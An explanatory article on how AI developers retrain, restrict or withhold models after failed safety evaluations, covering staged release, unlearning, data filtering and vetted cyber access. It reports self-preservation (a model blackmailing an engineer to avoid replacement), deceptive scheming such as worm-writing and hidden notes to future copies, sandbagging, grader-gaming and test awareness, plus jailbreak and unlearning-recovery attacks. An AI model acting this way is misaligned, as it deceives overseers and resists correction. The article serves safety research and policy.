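# Restricting an AI Model's Deployment After a Failed Safety Evaluation

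## Failed safety evaluations and the possible responses

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. This breadth makes it hard to foresee how people will use a model or what it will do when it acts on its own. Developers therefore run safety evaluations, structured tests of a model's dangerous skills, its conduct and the protections around it. If a result is bad enough, the developer has three broad options. It can retrain the model, keep it off the market, or release it in a narrower form, with fewer users, uses or tools. The third option is a restriction, which limits the model but leaves it in use.

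### What developers test, and what failing means

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, places these tests before the developer adds safeguards, because they aim to find the upper limit of a harmful skill. To bring out the skill, testers may train the model further, refine their prompts or connect the model to extra software. They often have to use a proxy because testing the skill directly would be unethical, as it would be to check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that testers can instead check whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test on synthesising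 a pathogen.

A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do. A tester might ask a model to tidy up a code base, tell it not to change one folder, and count how often it changes that folder anyway. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats propensity as a separate topic of study because what a model can do does not alone determine how likely harm is.

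A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop misuse. For example, testers might try to get past the filters and obtain information that would help someone create a new pathogen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by writing down a requirement, such as that users must be unable to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model, and naming the attackers they have in mind. Developers then gather evidence, for instance by paying people to attack the system, and decide whether it is sufficient. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already on the market, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

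"Failing" is an awkward word here, especially for capability tests, where a model that does badly at pathogen design is the safer one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. The review contrasts this with the position of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk sectors do. The disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof. An unexplained high score is already a reason to hold back if the developer must show that the model is safe, but only a reason to investigate if critics must show that it is dangerous.

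Each test is judged against the developer's safety bar, the level of risk, capability or safeguard strength at which the developer has said it will change its release plans. A model fails a capability evaluation when its dangerous capabilities reach the bar. It fails a behaviour evaluation when it misbehaves more often or more seriously than the developer has said it will accept. Safeguards fail an evaluation when attackers get past them too easily, or when the evidence is too weak to show that attackers can't.

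A bad capability result seldom determines by itself whether a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure common among its members. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add protections, test them, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore still release a model with alarming hacking skills if the safeguards are adequate, and restricting deployment is one way to strengthen them.

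Companies usually report whether a model reached a threshold, and rarely write that it "failed". Zvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a model "does not reach our indicative thresholds" for high capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety policy, which pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards" and also provides for a list of worrying capabilities whose thresholds and safeguards are not yet clear. The reported threshold may also be an early warning. Developers often set a buffer, measured in computing power or in months, so that a model reaches the threshold before it has the full dangerous capability.

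A company may make the weaker claim that it could not rule out a capability. This is often the most that testing supports, though it can sound evasive. *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that some problems may appear only in real-world use.

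The remaining way to describe a failed evaluation is to say that the safeguards fell short. The reader then has to ask what standard they fell short of. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

### Retraining, restricting and withholding

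Retraining changes the model through further training, a return to an earlier version or a new training run. Restricting changes the terms on which people can use the model, but not the model itself. Withholding means not releasing the model, or taking it out of service. Withholding can be conditional. For example, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for rules that block a model if it reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

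Developers can combine these options, and they often restrict a model to gain time for a repair. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts. The change makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding tracking before it lifts the limit.

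In the other story, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open to approved customers but decides not to, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. It withdraws the model entirely, trains its detection systems against the leaked model, tests the result and restores service. Both stories are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how often such measures work. The reasoning in the second still applies to any release limited to trusted users, because the restriction is only as strong as the security of their accounts.

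### A taxonomy of restrictions

Much of the vocabulary for limiting a model comes from O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They drew heavily on an earlier list by Shevlane and others, borrowed the idea of incident response from cybersecurity, and sorted the available measures into five categories. The Frontier Model Forum's later report on mitigations covers many of the same measures but groups them differently.

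| Category in O'Brien and colleagues | Examples | Nearest place in the Forum's report |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking people or groups; keeping a list of approved ones | Access control: user verification and tiered access |
| Limits on frequency of use | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on users or on applications | Access control: rate limits, as part of sandboxing |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Shorter memory within a session, no customer fine-tuning, output filters, less autonomy | Spread over several chapters; filters fall under detection and intervention |
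| Limits on use cases | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of a model, fewer tools | Access control: acceptable use policies, model permissions |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, deletion, a moratorium until independent review | None under access control |

The two schemes start from different situations. O'Brien and colleagues consider a model that is already in wide use when something goes wrong, so their user limits mostly take access away. The Frontier Model Forum describes a public version with full safeguards and a looser version for people the developer has checked, such as medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens for vaccine work. Both schemes require someone to verify identities, decide who qualifies and monitor what users do. The Forum also has a separate section on staged deployment, in which a developer begins with a small group under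 close monitoring and widens access as the controls prove effective.

The five categories do not correspond exactly to retraining, restricting and withholding. Shutdown is a form of withholding. The capability limits in the 2023 taxonomy include removing dangerous capabilities through further training, which is retraining. However, according to a footnote in the taxonomy, a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

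The right limit depends on how the harm scales. A single good answer about a pathogen may be enough to do damage, so slowing the user down achieves little, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. Misinformation does its damage through volume, so capping the number of outputs helps even if none are filtered. Developers can also combine measures, for instance by letting outside auditors fine-tune a model but not ordinary customers. Some limits can take effect automatically, which matters when a failure unfolds faster than staff can meet, while others require a human decision.

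### Hosted and downloadable models

All of these measures depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. With a hosted model, the user's prompt travels to the developer's servers, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Software on those servers checks the account and may pass the prompt to a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked. The model then runs, and another check may follow before the answer goes back to the user. The developer can change any of these steps at any time without the user's cooperation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can therefore do: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

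Open weights are model parameters, the numbers that a training run produces, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Once a user has a copy, their requests no longer go through the developer, who loses all of those powers over that copy. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a user can trivially switch it off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models as open weights in 2025, it acknowledged that it could neither add protections nor revoke access if attackers retrained them for harm. Apart from attaching a licence, the developer has to make its choices before release. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models from their framework, calling the restrictions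 "largely unenforceable" for them.

The advantages of open weights include private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. However, open weights also rule out much of the possible response to a failed evaluation. A developer that discovers a problem after release can retrain the next version but cannot restrict or withdraw the copies already in circulation.

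A developer that hosts its own model can still restrict it after release, though doing so can be difficult. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate far more to withdraw a model that runs inside hundreds of other products. If a hosted model's weights leak, people can download and run it themselves, and the developer can't restrict those copies.

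### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI was early to try both forms of release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The announcement named no threshold that the model had crossed. OpenAI acted on a general judgement about misuse, called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a somewhat larger version and sharing the biggest ones with selected research partners. It published a version about half the full size in August and the full model in November.

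The delay produced some evidence. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI treated the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. It is harder to say how much the restriction achieved. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers considered the policy a smart precaution and others considered it a publicity stunt. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is consistent with either view. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage of the release, because it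 was publishing the weights.

In June 2020, OpenAI chose to host GPT-3, explaining that it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses (OpenAI, 2020). It began with a private beta and approved customers case by case. Before an application could go live, reviewers asked how risky and open-ended it was, who its end users were and how its makers would deal with misuse. Developers also had to build in measures such as rate limits, user verification or human review. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

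OpenAI then loosened the controls in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list but kept reviewing applications (OpenAI, 2021). According to the change log in its *Usage Policies* (2025), in October 2022 it stopped requiring users to wait for approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register their applications. In a notice that a user copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction. In March 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the removal of the pre-launch review (Gizmodo, 2023).

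OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the caps had little effect on policy violations in a pilot study, and that the company came to suspect short posts were the greater risk. Many of the hundreds of actors it caught were misusing the model in ways it had not predicted or had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could discover that it had restricted the wrong feature and change course.

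Restricted release became prominent again in 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had vetted. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company later paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

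## What retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining is meant to remove the fault itself. The developer's options, from least to most expensive, are to go back to an earlier version, give the model more safety training, remove specific knowledge from it, or train a new model on filtered data.

What retraining can repair depends on what went wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, argues that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment adapts a model's conduct to context and people's preferences, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to get past them. The two kinds of repair also differ in what users lose. Security teams look for software flaws with much the same skill that criminals use, so removing that skill from a model also makes it less useful to defenders. Nobody has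 a legitimate use for a model that deceives the people it works for, so users would lose nothing if retraining removed that tendency. Restricting deployment only contains the problem, because approved customers still get the deceptive model.

### Returning to an earlier version

In a rollback, the developer directs its servers to an older set of weights without changing the newer model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to reduce the effect. They began the rollback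 on Monday, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

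The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later said this decision was "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

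A rollback is quick only if an earlier version without the fault exists, and it discards whatever else the update improved. It also leaves the cause of the fault in place for the next update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the company would also refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Further safety training

A developer that has no sound version to return to can train the model further. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights using examples of good behaviour or rewards for it. It needs far less data than pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The computing can be quick. One team fine-tuned a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 305 million tokens (fragments of words) in about 17 hours on two processors. Finding the cause of a fault and checking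 the repair can take much longer.

Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, shows that this kind of repair is valuable but hard to confirm. According to the model's system card, the safety report published with it, Anthropic had given an early snapshot to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought none of this would have worked in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

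Anthropic had seen similar results in its own tests. It attributed them largely to the snapshot's general tendency to obey harmful system prompts. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning. In one set of tests, the model had a system prompt to run a deceptive application, such as a medical advice service that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied much less often, about as often as earlier Claude models.

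That is good evidence that retraining repaired the obedience problem. The evidence on deception is weaker, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Some faults survived. In one fictional scenario, the final model was about to be replaced and had found out about an engineer's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails in the scenario described a replacement that shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to improve its chances of survival.

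Safety fine-tuning may also leave a dangerous ability in place, a limitation the 2023 taxonomy noted in training on human feedback. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that such training often covers capabilities with a "wrapper" that further fine-tuning may remove.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. In a method called circuit breaking, the developer collects harmful and harmless texts and records the model's internal activity as it processes each. The developer then trains small add-on components to keep the activity on harmless texts the same and to move the activity on harmful texts in a direction unrelated to the original, so that the model can no longer process the harmful texts properly. Many unlearning methods are forms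 of fine-tuning, so they take about as long as other fine-tuning.

These methods can appear to remove knowledge that an attacker can still recover. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which further training on a small amount of data restored the knowledge, sometimes even when the data were harmless and unrelated to the removed subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also lists jailbreaks and reworded questions as ways to recover it. Those two matter most for a hosted model, because an attacker can try them without access to the weights.

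*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) compared an unlearning method called MaxEnt with training on filtered data. Both were used to remove knowledge of fields such as virology and cybersecurity from models with 800 million parameters. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on malicious data, the unlearned model recovered to nearly the level of a model that had undergone neither treatment, while the filtered model recovered much less. The researchers concluded that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

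### Filtering the training data

An attacker cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could help someone build a weapon. (This is Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, not the O'Brien of the 2023 taxonomy.) They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed the relevant texts from some models' training data.

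The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a blocklist and passed more than 90% of them without further review. The second ran the remaining documents through a small classifier to determine which to discard. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

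To measure the result, the researchers used a public set of questions on dual-use biology, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. The set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

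The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on texts about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially. By the researchers' measure, they withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

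This is the best evidence that filtering outlasts a shallow fix, but it has considerable limits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than extra steps. The question set and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

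The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the missing knowledge in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training data lacked. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers see a possible advantage for hosted models, since a developer could connect a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only.

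Three studies from 2026 refine the method:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering achieved a factor of about 30. They also tested the worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it, and found that the filtered models learned this better than unfiltered ones.
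- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that actively made the model worse at medicine. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone to reach the level of an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression has to be weighed against performance on the knowledge the developer wants to keep.
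- Roland and colleagues confined each risky subject to a removable module, so that deleting the module had nearly the same effect as filtering. Four modules allow sixteen versions of a model from one training run, and a developer could give the virology version to an approved laboratory and no one else. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, compared with unfiltered models of the same size, and so did Roland and colleagues. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger filtered models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects that filtering was supposed to remove.

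O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 processors, but the pretraining run that must follow generally takes months for a leading model. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model is therefore more likely to use filtering for its next one. The developer also has to know what to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* identifies accurate labelling of so much text as the critical difficulty.

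### Skills that come with general ability

Filtering suits knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data, such as techniques for altering a virus. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on programming and general problem-solving, which are much of what customers pay for.

Anthropic has tried to limit its models' cyber capabilities during training. ITPro reported that the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" these capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general.

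The omission may have somewhat weakened the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which is more dangerous than the ability to find them. Quartz (2026) reported that in tests of both abilities, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, against 80% for the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 built working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This gap would suit defenders, who need to find flaws more often than exploit them. However, the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the training choice. Anthropic did not rely on the gap, and released Opus 5 with classifiers that block requests to write exploits.

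Filtering harmful text from the training data may not remove bad tendencies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than the unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge. This conjecture fits the results so far. If it is right, a developer whose model fails a behaviour evaluation cannot expect much from removing the offending text and has to rely on training the model to behave differently.

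### Training to the test

The obvious way to retrain a model that failed a safety evaluation is to train it on situations like the one it failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after the blackmail results for Claude Opus 4 and similar findings on other companies' models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

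The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and showed the assistant resisting temptation. Training on these reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. They then changed the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, which lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on examples like those three tests did not reduce misbehaviour on other measures that the researchers had held back, so a developer that looked only at the three tests would have wrongly declared the problem solved. The researchers call this approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios of this kind, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far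 more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

Kutasov and colleagues did better with training material that looked nothing like the tests. They wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and it produced the model that did best on a broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. Anthropic was grading its own models, partly with an older version of its audit, so an outside replication would be valuable.

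A model may learn to pass a test without learning the behaviour the test is meant to check, possibly because it has learned to aim for whatever its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, in training or in a test. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded honesty, while the company's leaders wanted the task finished. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by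 breaking an explicit promise.

Researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the described grader during training. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%. A developer could therefore have cut its promise-breaking to 9% merely by changing what it expected the grader to reward.

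Højmark and colleagues argue that if a model tries to satisfy its graders, retraining it after a failed behaviour evaluation may only teach it what graders want in that setting, without changing its general strategy. More varied training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores well everywhere. They cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI and Apollo study of training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. That training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, so their figures do not show how often a finished product would behave this way.

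A model that recognises a test can also make it harder to check whether retraining worked. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between a grader's preference and a user's as a test, and sided with the user. Apollo found that the early version of Claude Opus 4 could deliberately underperform when it read that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. A developer could mistake a capability hidden in this way for one that retraining had removed. An automated search for explicit signs that the final Opus 4 recognised a test found only 5 possible cases in 414 test conversations. Such a search can detect only what a model writes down, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its expectations about a grader without mentioning them.

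Test material can get into training by accident. Anthropic found that about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its experiments on deceptive models had ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data. Early versions sometimes repeated details of the experiment's fictional setting as though they were real. Further training removed most of this behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model.

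Developers therefore need fresh tests after each repair. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one such effort from 2026, after the company had made progress on the original blackmail scenarios. Researchers tried many new simulated workplaces and found leading models altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

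## Limiting access to vetted users

Retraining is a poor remedy for a dangerous skill that honest users also need, such as finding software flaws. A defender and an attacker may send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful programmer or a thief. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both requests or allow both.

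Under vetted access, the developer checks people and organisations in advance, then gives those it approves a model that others can't use, or the same model with fewer safeguards. Companies often call this trusted access. Most of the programmes that began in 2026 concern hacking, though Anthropic also runs one for life scientists, according to its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### From application to removal

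OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

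The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above the ordinary service. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised security assessments, in which a team probes a system with its owner's permission. What each tier unlocks depends on the model, as these examples from OpenAI's guide show:

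| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals apply for OpenAI's Daybreak on a web page. They must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. In a company, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask applicants who they are, what security work they do and which account they will use. It weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

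Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can't easily check that permission, so it keeps some filters on. When it opened GPT-5.5 to approved defenders, OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

To keep outsiders from taking over approved accounts, OpenAI requires individual members to register a physical security key, a device holding a credential that nobody can copy to another machine. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, and anyone who later removes this protection can lose their approval.

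After approval, access must still be turned on before the safeguards loosen. In a company, an administrator does this for particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. The company's other traffic stays under the standard safeguards.

OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual accounts affected and invited their owners to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them. The company did not say in its notice whether the fault had let in people it should have refused.

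### Customers the developer cannot see

A developer can remove an approved user for misuse only if it notices the misuse. OpenAI runs automated monitors for suspicious activity, but some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Others reach the model through another company's platform. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*, OpenAI may place extra limits on its more permissive models in both settings, because the company knows less about the user and the request.

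Daybreak's rules reflect the same concern. Approval does not include zero data retention. An organisation with zero data retention that wants GPT-6 Cyber must set up a separate arrangement for safety checks, and every organisation using that model must connect from approved internet addresses. Members also may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, which would open it to people OpenAI had never checked.

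Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires members to let the company retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. The program also excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Bedrock does not yet let Anthropic's staff review the requests that automated monitors flag.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented case of vetted access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the weeks before, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering and wrote working attacks for many.

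Anthropic described three examples of flaws that developers had already patched. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

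Anthropic said it decided against general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on a less risky model. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. This was a reason not to withhold the model altogether, since defenders would then have gained nothing from the delay.

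Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, and called the effort Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

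On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 partners in over 15 countries to the existing group of about 50. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that it did not have safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version with conservative filters, while Glasswing members moved to a successor, Mythos 5. A US government order temporarily cut off access to Mythos 5 that month.

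In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions and which Anthropic vets with the US government.

By then, the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic considered this total an undercount because it came from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Anthropic or its partners had rated more than 33,000 as critical or high in severity.

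These figures support the claim that vetted users used the model, but they do not measure how much safer anyone became, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. In June, Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. In October, when it announced a new programme for defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

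### The unauthorised access of April 2026

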